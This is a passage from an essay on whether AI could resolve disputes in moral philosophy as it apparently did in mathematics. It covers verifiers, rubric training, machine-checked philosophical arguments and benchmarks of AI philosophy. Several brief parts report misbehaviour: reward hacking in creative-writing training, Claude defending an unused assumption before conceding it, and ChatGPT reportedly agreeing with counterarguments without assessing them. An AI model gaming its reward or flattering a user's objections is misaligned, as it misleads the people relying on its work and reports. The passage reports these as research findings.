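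OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, and a proof containing such an error would not have passed the checker. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

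The withdrawals show how mathematicians deal with mistakes. Somebody identified a specific error, and OpenAI withdrew every paper that relied on it. Philosophers who reject Singer's rescue principle have no comparable way to get papers that build on it withdrawn.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in about six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. They include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the same overall form as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure.

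This is the best evidence so far that a large supply of cognitive labour can end long deadlocks. Some of these problems had defeated able people for generations, and many of those apparently needed more and better thinking of a familiar kind, rather than an entirely new method or more than human ability. But unlike mathematicians, moral philosophers might not be able to recognise the answers when they come.

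### Whether checking explains the results

Automatic checking does not fully explain AI's progress in mathematics, because AI systems did not find most of their proofs by producing huge numbers of guesses and letting a checker reject the bad ones. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. According to an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found ordinary arguments first and put them into formal code afterwards. For the October release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result, which Leech and colleagues point out rules out swarms of thousands of AI agents. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, and by mid-November only the original three had been withdrawn.

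The mix of results also suggests that AI does not depend heavily on easy checking. A counterexample is often easier to check than a long general proof, so a system that depended heavily on easy checking should produce mostly counterexamples, but only 78 of the 372 results in the October release were counterexamples. Among the 300 most discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

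The best models can tell good mathematical arguments from bad ones without running a checker. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who include several leading experts on formal proof, say in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally. Models most likely learn to judge arguments partly by training on a very large number of problems with checkable answers. Similarly, a chess player who has lost thousands of games can recognise a bad move without playing the game to the end. If so, checkers still matter a great deal, but mainly during training.

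Mathematics has other advantages that partly explain the speed-up, including unusually precise questions. Some questions still need clarifying. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom, when compiling a list of Erdős's problems, had to choose the most sensible version of those Erdős had stated ambiguously. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a list of 50 unsolved problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution. It is hard to imagine a similar list for normative ethics.

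Mathematicians also have a great deal of reliable material to learn from. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Lean's large library of checked mathematics as the main reason for using it. Philosophers have also written plenty, but nobody can mark which of their arguments succeed. A model trained on the literature about famine relief will learn what philosophers on each side tend to say. There are far more novels than formal proofs, yet AI has improved faster at proofs than at creative writing, which suggests that text alone is not enough.

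Shared axioms are a more serious rival explanation, because they seem to make a verifier possible. A proof checker establishes only that a theorem follows from certain axioms. If half of mathematicians rejected one of those axioms, the program would work just as well but settle far fewer questions. The lack of a verifier in ethics may therefore result from the premise deniability that Chalmers describes, in which case better software would not fix it.

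Software is a partial exception, because programmers need no common axioms about what a payroll program ought to do. The customer decides, and the programmers write tests to match. A person can use AI in the same way to work out the consequences of moral principles they already accept. But the standard then comes from that person, and people with different standards will get different answers.

### Training without a verifier

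Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve AI in subjects without automatic checking, and they have made progress since 2025. Most of their methods replace the verifier with a second model that judges the answers. In the simplest method, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gave the judge a rubric, a list of written criteria for the particular question. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient when to call an ambulance. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

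A small model trained this way scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained with simple ratings on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. A comparison on 1,000 of the conversations shows that the source of the rubrics made a large difference.

| How the judge marked answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A simple rating | 23.9% |
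| A rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics written without a reference answer captured about two-thirds of the improvement over simple ratings. The rest depended on having a good reference answer. A single generic list of criteria also did worse than lists written for each question.

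Creative writing has less agreed standards than medicine, and Motwani and colleagues found clear signs of reward hacking there. When they trained a small model against a fixed rubric, its marks rose almost to the maximum, but its stories were not consistently better than the original model's. They then had the judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compare pairs of stories instead of giving marks, and every 100 training steps they gave it a new criterion that counted for half of the total. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time.

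This result matters for the labour diagnosis because it shows that a model can improve by judging its own work, without a verifier, new human data or a more capable teacher. The improvement relies on good stories being easier to recognise than to write, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks the same is true of good philosophy. However, a story has largely succeeded if nearly all careful readers prefer it, whereas a moral argument that nearly all readers prefer might still have a false conclusion, at least if moral realism is true.

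Rubrics suit medicine better than moral philosophy because doctors have seen which treatments work, so they can agree on what belongs in a good answer. If philosophers wrote rubrics for the question of how much the rich owe the poor, a utilitarian might give marks for counting everybody's welfare equally, and a Kantian for respecting what people are entitled to keep. Training a model on either rubric would make it a better advocate for the view of the rubric's author. Both philosophers could agree to reward clear premises, accurate facts and fair treatment of objections, but a model trained on those criteria would probably write excellent papers on either side.

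There is some evidence that skill at reasoning carries over from checkable subjects to the rest, though probably not completely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes an experiment in which a mixture of checkable problems and rubric-marked questions worked better than either alone. Gunjal and colleagues found a benefit in the opposite direction, with rubric training raising scores by up to 7 percent on hard science questions with known answers. But if skill carried over completely, performance on open-ended tasks would have kept pace with mathematics and code, and Motwani and colleagues say that the gap has widened as developers have done more training on checkable tasks.

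### Dai's prediction and Christiano's reply

Wei Dai expected something like this well before AI could prove important theorems. In an online discussion, Dai observed that computers had first helped with the activities people understand best in mathematical terms, such as scientific calculation, finding proofs and playing chess. Dai argued that moral philosophy would be among the last to benefit much, because people hardly understand what they are doing when they try to work out their values and do not know how they would recognise a correct answer.

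Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that AI might speed up technology more than philosophy, but thought Dai overestimated the difference. He also expected philosophical mistakes to do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", or roughly a hundred years' worth of thinking. He described both estimates as tentative. Christiano wanted to treat philosophy falling behind technology as a separate problem from keeping AI systems under control. He disagreed with people who argued that humanity must answer many different philosophical questions before building advanced AI, since it would then be stuck with whatever answers it had.

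The results of 2026 support Dai's prediction about which subjects would come first, but only part of the explanation. AI learned to come up with proofs even though nobody has a good theory of how mathematicians do it. People did, however, understand how to check a proof. So of Dai's two reasons for pessimism about ethics, the lack of a way to recognise correct answers now looks much more important than ignorance of how philosophers think. The creative writing experiments also fit Christiano's view that the difference is smaller than Dai feared, since they show real gains in a subject that nobody can describe mathematically.

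Another participant, more hopeful than either of them, argued that AI could make many of science's error-correcting processes far easier to carry out, including cross-examination, consistency tests and scored forecasts. Applying these to every kind of question, the participant argued, should bring people's views much closer together. Dai replied that philosophers and scientists seem to make progress in different ways, so it would be suspicious if the same techniques worked equally well for both. Dai also noted that cryptography is full of intelligent, careful people, most of whom are not particularly good at philosophy. The comparison is anecdotal, but it is a reason to doubt that skill in checkable subjects will carry over to philosophy on its own.

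Dai didn't rule out a better method. Before anyone invented logic, a sceptic could have said that a proof is good only in the sense that people find it convincing. Logic gave people a standard that didn't depend on anyone's reaction. Philosophical arguments might have such a standard too, although nobody knows what it would be.

### What a partial verifier could check in ethics

Parts of many moral arguments can already be checked. Singer's argument about famine relief contains a claim that its conclusion follows from its premises, claims about the effects of donations, and a moral principle. Different procedures could test the first two kinds of claim.

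| Part of the argument | Possible check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | A proof checker, once somebody has put the argument into formal code | Whether the premises are true |
| Whether a person's moral judgements are consistent | A search for contradictions | Which judgement to give up |
| Whether a donation of $5,000 saves a life | Trials, and forecasts scored against results | How much people should give up to save a life |
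| What a theory implies about a particular case | Calculation, if the theory is precise enough | Whether an unwelcome implication refutes the theory |
| Whether the rescue principle is true | None that both sides accept | The main disagreement |

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but does not show that the statement means what its author thinks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the theorem becomes false if someone states it for all natural numbers, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

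A Lean expert would notice that mistake immediately, but others are harder to spot. For about 38 of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and in some cases it covered only intermediate steps. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library. But mathematicians at least agree on what the definitions should capture. Two philosophers could formalise "comparable moral importance" in different ways, prove opposite conclusions from their versions of Singer's premises, and each object that the other had formalised a different concept.

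Checks on facts are reliable but slow. A trial of a charity's work may take years and produce one result, whereas a proof checker can check thousands of attempted proofs in a day. Researchers could use such trials to correct a moral argument, but the trials would provide very little data for training a model.

Consistency is quick to check, so developers could use it in training. A model would probably get much better at finding contradictions in moral theories, which philosophers now do slowly. But a consistent utilitarian theory and a consistent Kantian one would receive the same mark, so training would not favour either. A model could also get high marks by avoiding difficult commitments. For example, the theory that every act is permissible contains no contradictions, depends on no disputed facts and gives a clear verdict in every case, so it would pass checks for all three.

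## Formalizing philosophical arguments and checking them by machine

A proof checker can test a philosophical argument once someone has written it in a formal language. Logicians have done this for about twenty years, mostly with arguments about God, abstract objects and rights. Their results show how much automatic checking can achieve in a subject where people dispute the premises.

Researchers use several kinds of program to check arguments. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks a proof that a person or an AI system has written. An automated theorem prover searches for a proof by itself. A model finder looks for a countermodel, which is an imaginary situation in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. A single countermodel shows that the argument is invalid. Isabelle includes Sledgehammer, which passes problems to several automated provers, and a model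 finder called Nitpick.

### From English to a formal proof

Singer's argument about famine relief can illustrate the steps.

1. Choose a logic. Ordinary logic has no symbol for "ought", and the simplest logic of obligation has trouble with duties that depend on whether people do their other duties. Suppose Jones ought to visit his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he visits, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't visit, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he doesn't visit. In the simplest logic, the natural translation implies both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to.
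2. Translate each premise. The rescue principle becomes a statement about every person and every bad thing. The translator has to decide whether to define "comparable moral importance" or leave it as a basic term.
3. Check validity. A prover tries to derive the conclusion that people ought to give money. With a strictly literal translation, it will fail.
4. Search for countermodels. A model finder could describe someone who ought to prevent a death and could do so either by giving money or by working as a nurse. This person need not give money.
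5. Make hidden assumptions explicit. The argument becomes formally valid if giving is the only way people can prevent these deaths, and if people who ought to achieve something ought to take the only means to it. Most readers of Singer's essay probably supply these assumptions without noticing.
6. Check consistency. Every conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so a valid argument is worthless if its premises can't all be true. A model finder can rule this out by describing a situation in which they are.

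Isabelle's own logic has no symbols for "necessarily" or "ought", but users can define them. The usual technique, explained in Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta's *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019), treats a proposition as a function that returns true or false for each possible world, or way things could have been. "Necessarily p" then means that p is true in every possible world, and "given p, it ought to be that q" can mean that q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. The provers can then treat a philosophical argument as ordinary mathematics.

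### God and abstract objects

In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God, defined as that than which nothing greater can be conceived, must exist. Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reconstructed his argument with three premises, and the theorem prover Prover9 then derived the conclusion from only one of them. The premise was that if the greatest conceivable thing did not exist in reality, something conceivable would be greater than it. In the logic they used, this comparison can be true only if the phrase "the greatest conceivable thing" refers to something. But by definition, nothing conceivable is greater than the thing it refers to. Assuming that this thing does not exist in reality therefore leads to a contradiction, so it must exist in reality.

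The simpler proof may help sceptics more than believers. Sceptics now know that rejecting either of the other two premises would not defeat the argument, and that the third contains nearly everything in dispute.

The logician Kurt Gödel left notes for a proof of God's existence that defines God as a being with every "positive" property. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo put the argument into a form that computers could check, in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013). During this work, an automated theorem prover called LEO-II found an inconsistency in Gödel's own axioms that philosophers had missed.

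Gödel's mistake was to define an essence of a thing as a property that entails all of the thing's properties, without requiring that the thing have the essence itself. Nothing can be different from itself, so the property of being different from itself trivially entails every other property, which makes it an essence of everything. Gödel also counted necessary existence as a positive property, and he defined a thing as existing necessarily if each of its essences must belong to something. His axioms imply that something could have any given positive property, so something could exist necessarily. Since being different from itself would be one of that thing's essences, something would then have to be different from itself, which is a contradiction.

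The logician Dana Scott had avoided the problem by adding the missing requirement when he copied out the notes. His version is valid but implies that everything true is necessarily true, so nothing could have happened differently. Jordan Howard Sobel had already noticed this, and the provers quickly confirmed it. C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each amended the argument to avoid this result, and computer checks confirmed that their amendments worked. *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026) examines the same problem again.

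Zalta's own metaphysics also needed a repair. In his theory, ordinary things have properties in the usual way, while abstract objects can also "encode" them. Sherlock Holmes, for example, encodes being a detective, though no actual detective is Holmes. For any set of properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly those. This leads to a contradiction for the property of encoding some property that one does not have, because the abstract object that encodes only this property has it if and only if it doesn't.

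Zalta knew about this paradox and had written the rules of his language to exclude it. When Daniel Kirchner implemented the theory in Isabelle, he found that the paradox could return through phrases of the form "the thing such that ...". Zalta and his colleagues changed the theory so that some expressions, including the paradoxical ones, do not stand for any property. The work also improved a smaller result, Zalta's proof that the theory requires at least six properties. The smallest model has two possible worlds and two individuals that can differ in their properties, which makes four combinations of world and individual. A property can hold or fail to hold in each, so the model has 2⁴ = 16 properties. The team then proved within the theory that there must be at least 16.

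Zalta accepted a correction to his own theory and helped write the paper reporting it. Philosophers seldom respond this way when someone objects to one of their premises. But these corrections all concerned consistency and proof, and none settled whether God or abstract objects exist.

### Gewirth's argument for rights

The most detailed example in ethics concerns an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. He tried to show that anyone who acts at all, however selfishly, must accept that other people have rights. If he were right, opponents could not escape by denying a moral premise, because the argument would not start from one. In outline, it goes like this:

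1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. I therefore regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore hold that I have a right to them, so other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

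Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle and obtained a valid proof, which a laptop can check in under a second. Nitpick found a model with one person and two possible worlds, which showed that the axioms were consistent. But the proof needed nine axioms, including three that Gewirth had not stated in this form.

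| Premise added | What it allows the proof to do | How an opponent could object |
|---|---|---|
| If something is possible, and an agent must regard it as good, it ought to come about | Move from valuing my freedom and well-being to an obligation | What is good for me may give me a reason to pursue it without giving anyone else a duty |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | Conclude that I ought to be able to have freedom and well-being | Probably few people would |
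| Something is impossible exactly when somebody successfully interferes with it | Conclude that nobody ought to interfere | An incurable illness can make well-being impossible without anyone interfering |

The second premise replaces the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can", which was not enough for the proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think the new version is closer to what Gewirth wrote. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which presents the same case, says the issues that the provers helped find in Gewirth's argument are minor. The first premise matters more to Gewirth's critics, because it contains the step they had always disputed.

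Alasdair MacIntyre, for instance, objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something does not give a person a right to it, because rights depend on socially established rules. Bernard Williams argued that an agent can want others not to interfere without thinking they have a duty not to. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did not set out to defend Gewirth, and their proof does not answer these objections. In their formal language, the obligation in the first premise belongs to nobody in particular, so whatever I must regard as good can generate a duty for everyone. Williams would have rejected this. Critics can no longer call this version of the argument invalid, but they can use the formalization to identify exactly which premise to deny.

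The formal proof does give some support to Gewirth's step 6. Some critics thought he needed a further moral principle to get from one agent's rights to everybody's. The proof never relies on who the agent is, so given the other axioms, this step requires only logic. Gewirth also thought his conclusion was necessary, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller could confirm this only for a special kind of necessity, like that of "I am here now", which is true whenever anybody says it even though the speaker could have been elsewhere.

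### Whether the translation is faithful

As in mathematics, a proof assistant can't check whether a formula means what its author intended. Gewirth's rights are claims against other people, but the formal definition forbids interference by anyone, including the person who has the right. By that definition, people who ruin their own health violate their own rights. The proof is still valid, so Isabelle accepted it.

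A formalization of Parfit's mere addition paradox shows how much can depend on such choices. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2023) encoded the judgements that A is better than B, that A+ is at least as good as A, and that B is better than A+. B is a population as large as A+ in which everyone has the same welfare, somewhat lower than in A. Sledgehammer proved that these judgements are inconsistent if "at least as good as" is transitive. Nitpick found them consistent with a weaker rule that only forbids circles in which each outcome is strictly better than the next. A could then be better than B, and B better than A+, while A and A+ were equally good. Weakening transitivity in this way is less drastic than abandoning all such restrictions, and Parent and Benzmüller think philosophers have generally overlooked the option.

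They also found that the three judgements were consistent with quasi-transitivity, which requires only "strictly better than" to be transitive. This is puzzling because if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A should be better than A+, which contradicts the second judgement. The encoding avoids the contradiction because it applies the rule to possible worlds and allows one population to correspond to several worlds. In a model they print for the case without transitivity, one world counts as containing both A and A+, which no premise forbids. The programs handled the formulas correctly, but a philosopher still has to decide whether the formulas describe populations in Parfit's sense.

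People have also formalized results that ethicists borrow from economics. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021) covers ways of combining individual preferences into a group choice. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some quantity.

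Language models can now do most of the work of formalizing arguments and checking them by machine. In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) used one to formalize 20 papers on economics and computation, including some on voting and college admissions, in Lean without writing any of the code. The process revealed unstated assumptions, small errors and some true theorems with faulty proofs, but no fatal mistakes. If such gaps are common in papers that already contain mathematical proofs, they are probably more common in ethics.

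Garg reports that most errors in the formalizations came from translating the papers' statements into Lean, a step Lean can't check. Sometimes the code assumed a claim it was supposed to prove. To catch such errors, one model translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and another compares the result with the original paper. These models may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the code, and people have checked few of the translations.

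Nobody appears to have published an error rate for translations of moral arguments into Lean or Isabelle. The closest evidence concerns an earlier step, finding the premises and conclusion in a philosopher's prose. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, had a model extract arguments from three encyclopedia articles on ethical theories. Expert reviewers rejected about a third of the arguments because they paraphrased the article unfaithfully, had premises that did not support the conclusion, or had trivial conclusions.

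The researchers then gave 12 models either the premises or the conclusion of each remaining argument and asked for the missing part. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a measure called F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 penalises extra answers, so a model that gives the right conclusion along with two wrong ones scores only 0.5. Claude Opus 4.5's score for finding premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66 when the researchers told it how many to find, so the low scores partly reflect how the models presented their answers. The scores are also imprecise because the model that marked the answers agreed only moderately with a human marker. No philosophers took the test for comparison.

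The rejected third is more worrying for machine checking than the scores are, because an unfaithful paraphrase can pass a proof checker as easily as a faithful one. Philosophers would have to read each argument to find the unfaithful paraphrases.

Legal researchers have a similar problem when they turn statutes into code. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) has nine models formalize provisions of EU law and compares the versions by the decisions they lead to. Philosophers could compare two formalizations of Singer's rescue principle in the same way, by applying both to a hundred cases and looking at those where the verdicts differ. They would not need to read much code, but they would have to agree on what the principle implies in those cases.

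*Thinking Machines* (2025) warns that automatic translation may bypass the reflection that formalizing by hand requires, including thinking about which commitments an argument really needs. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller learned what Gewirth's argument was missing by trying to complete the proof. If an AI system silently added the missing premises, readers would get a valid proof but could easily miss the most important thing about it, that it depends on those premises. Garg's system reduces this risk by listing any assumptions it had to add.

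### Agreement about what follows

In a reply to Leiter's post on secular ethics, the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane distinguished between agreement about what follows from what and agreement about what is true. Mathematicians agree widely, and increasingly, about what follows from what. He thought it much less clear that they agree about what is true, since they can agree that a theorem follows from the axioms without agreeing that the axioms are true. Ethicists could also largely settle what follows from what by putting their theories into formal languages, but he called this kind of agreement uninteresting in ethics.

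The formalizations so far support his prediction, but "uninteresting" is too harsh. Formalizing Parfit's 2016 argument about populations before he published it, for instance, might have exposed the gap that Broome describes. Checked results are also easier to build on. *phiLean* is an open-source project to build a shared Lean library of arguments for philosophers, like the one mathematicians have. It would help with the problem Thornley describes, that philosophers can't rely on one another's work.

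Agreement about what follows from what is more useful to mathematicians than to moral philosophers, because most mathematicians work from the same axioms, while utilitarians and Kantians do not. Nobody has counted how much disagreement in ethics is about whether conclusions follow from their premises, but little of the disagreement in the best-known disputes is. Hardly anyone rejects Singer's conclusion because of the gaps in his logic. Philosophers who accept Ng's theorem still disagree about which condition to give up. Parfit and Williams could have agreed about every inference and still disagreed about whether the man who doesn't want his medicine has a reason to take it.

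The amount also depends on how people state their arguments. Anyone can make an invalid argument valid by adding the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. People who thought the conclusion didn't follow will then reject the new premise. This is roughly what happened to Gewirth's argument, though the added premises were more informative. The critics still objected, but they now disputed whether the premises were true instead of whether the conclusion followed.

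Disagreement about what a principle implies is probably more common within each tradition. Kantians, for example, dispute whether Kant's principles forbid lying to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. More labour could help here, because each side could formalize its reading of those principles and work out the implications. If the implications differed, the Kantians would know they had been defending different principles, though they would still have to decide which to accept.

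## How well AI systems do moral philosophy so far

AI systems could bring much agreement in ethics only if they were good at judging which principles to accept, and there is little evidence that they are. They can write philosophy that experts rate highly, and the best ones are fairly good at telling strong objections from weak ones. But Strohmaier, who works on both AI and philosophy at Cambridge and is optimistic about combining them, wrote in *AI for Philosophy* (2026) that he knew of no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

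### Papers and tools

Graham Clay and Ontiveros, who proposed AI tools for philosophers in 2023, now have a prototype called Pensatura, built to do philosophy on a large scale. It works on philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give an AI system that helped design the tests of its own performance. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, November 2026) describes how Pensatura runs many AI tasks that read sources, develop arguments and look for objections. It stores each argument's premises with a claim about how they support the conclusion, and it checks formalized arguments in Lean.

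Pensatura uses about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, roughly the length of 15,000 books, and Clay expects it to use hundreds of billions by early 2027. No philosophy department could read or write that much. But Clay is asking other philosophers to help decide what would count as success, so it is hard to say how much progress this work has made.

A few months earlier, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, the journal that ran Singer's essay on famine, published an article written mostly by Anthropic's language model Claude. The listed author is Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares himself to a heavy-handed supervisor of a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. According to Svensson (2026),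 in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, the journal knew about Claude's role, and the only reason Claude is not a co-author is that the publisher does not allow it. Goldstein's account drew more than 340 comments, and the journal soon banned AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

The article shows that Claude can write at a professional standard under close supervision. It is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone, because Goldstein chose the thesis and his corrections may have removed fatal mistakes. The editor also described publication as an experiment, so this was not an ordinary test of quality. Other AI-written papers may have passed such a test. Amos Wollen, in an article linked by Weinberg (2026) in *Mini-Heap*, says that some philosophers publish work written with AI without disclosing it, but outsiders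 can't tell how much of the thinking in those papers came from a model.

Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell are running a competition that may provide better evidence, since they want other philosophers to be able to see what AI can do. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes one would-be entrant, an AI agent called Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words but had trouble with the rule that every entry needs a human custodian.

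### Finding and judging objections

Testing a philosophical view requires finding objections and recognising which ones work. The best data on the second skill come from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which is based on the idea that people can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions. For example, supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant if the utilitarian was discussing only finite cases.

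The researchers collected 951 objections to short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Human experts scored each objection from 0 to 1, and language models then scored the same objections. If a model ranked two objections to the same text in the wrong order, its error was the difference between their human scores. For instance, if the human scores were 0.9 and 0.3 and the model scored the second objection higher, the error was 0.6. The average error was 0.173 for random scores, 0.158 for GPT-3.5, 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best of the models.

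GPT-5 therefore made less than half the error of random guessing. Its error can't be expected to reach zero, because the experts also disagreed with one another. Four of them scored the strength of one objection to a voting system between 0.55 and 0.94. The scores may slightly overstate the models' ability. The researchers' own long objections were nearly always strong and the model-written ones were often weak, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the style.

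Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest mistakes on an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The objection was that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 only reports a belief, and people can accept that report without thinking that Bertie ought to do anything. The moral claim is in premise 2, which implies that Aunt Dahlia is right about what people ought to do. Opus 4 missed this and gave the objection 0.9.

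Allowing models to reason at length before answering made little difference. It reduced Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it does not carry over to philosophy. Written reasoning looked a little more useful in *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of 46 tests of skill with arguments. It was the best method for judging the quality of arguments, but this was still the hardest skill for the five families of models tested.

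There is less evidence about how well AI systems find objections. Language models wrote about half of the objections in Cooper and colleagues' collection, and these were disproportionately weak. The collection probably makes the models look worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately included some objections that had misled AI judges.

### Blind ratings of complete answers

AI systems have done better when philosophers marked complete answers. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, recruited 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy students, graduates and professors in 2023. Each year until 2025, those still taking part marked anonymous answers to philosophical questions. They also wrote the questions, choosing ones they thought would best separate people from AI. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one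 of these questions at random, and a language model answered all of them. The average marks, out of 5, were:

| Year | Model | AI answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025, GPT-4.5 scored higher than the professors on all six qualities the markers assessed. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). However, a professor could easily get a random question outside their field, so a logician might have had to write about art. With only eleven human answers a year, the small lead in originality could also be due to chance.

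In interviews, the same people became more doubtful that AI could really do philosophy. Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* that they drew sharper boundaries around what counted as philosophical thinking as they recognised AI's formal skill. This may be partly prejudice, since they preferred the AI answers when they didn't know who had written them. But conversation may also reveal weaknesses that a single answer hides. When one participant challenged a model's argument for free will in 2025, the model either repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. A critic quoted by Weinberg reports that ChatGPT instead tends to agree with a counterargument without assessing how good it is.

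Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates but below PhD students. This is only an impression, but it fits Strohmaier's experience that philosophy papers that models write from a simple prompt either disappoint or need a lot of human help. A model can write a good short answer and still be unable to develop an original argument over thirty pages.

### An experiment with new proofs

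Theorems like Ng's seem a natural task for AI, because people can check the proofs. In 2026, a blogger tried asking Claude for new impossibility proofs in moral philosophy, without saying which version of Claude it was. There were three sessions with different instructions, and each produced one result:

- People can't escape Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 by being uncertain which moral theory is right. The blogger found this somewhat interesting but fairly obvious.
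- If a system of values combines total welfare with concern for whoever has the most severe complaint, it either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale. The definition of reducing complaints did all the work in this proof, so the part about welfare was irrelevant.
- Five reasonable rules for a well-behaved AI agent can't all be satisfied. This was a trivial case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970, which says that a society can't always respect both individual liberty and unanimous preferences.

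The blogger checked the proofs only briefly, and a reader who had tried using language models for formal philosophy soon found more problems. The first proof included an unused assumption. Claude nearly admitted this, then defended the assumption, and finally conceded that the result held without it. The second proof had "e.g." in the formal statement of an axiom, which left the axiom's meaning unclear.

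These results were modest mainly because Claude chose uninteresting things to prove. Well-known ethical proofs often use simple mathematics. Ng's theorem matters because he found a conflict between claims that many people believed, whereas Claude found conflicts that were obvious or already known. But Claude noticed without being asked that the second proof relied on a definition and that the third was a special case. The blogger therefore suggested having many copies of Claude write dozens of proofs while another model removed the trivial ones.

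The reader was surprised that AI's skill in mathematics had not carried over further to philosophy, possibly because models learn from text that contains little bad mathematics but a huge amount of bad philosophy. Three quick sessions can't show much about what AI can do, and given its record in mathematics, a longer attempt with a stronger model might well produce something useful.

### Tasks with little evidence

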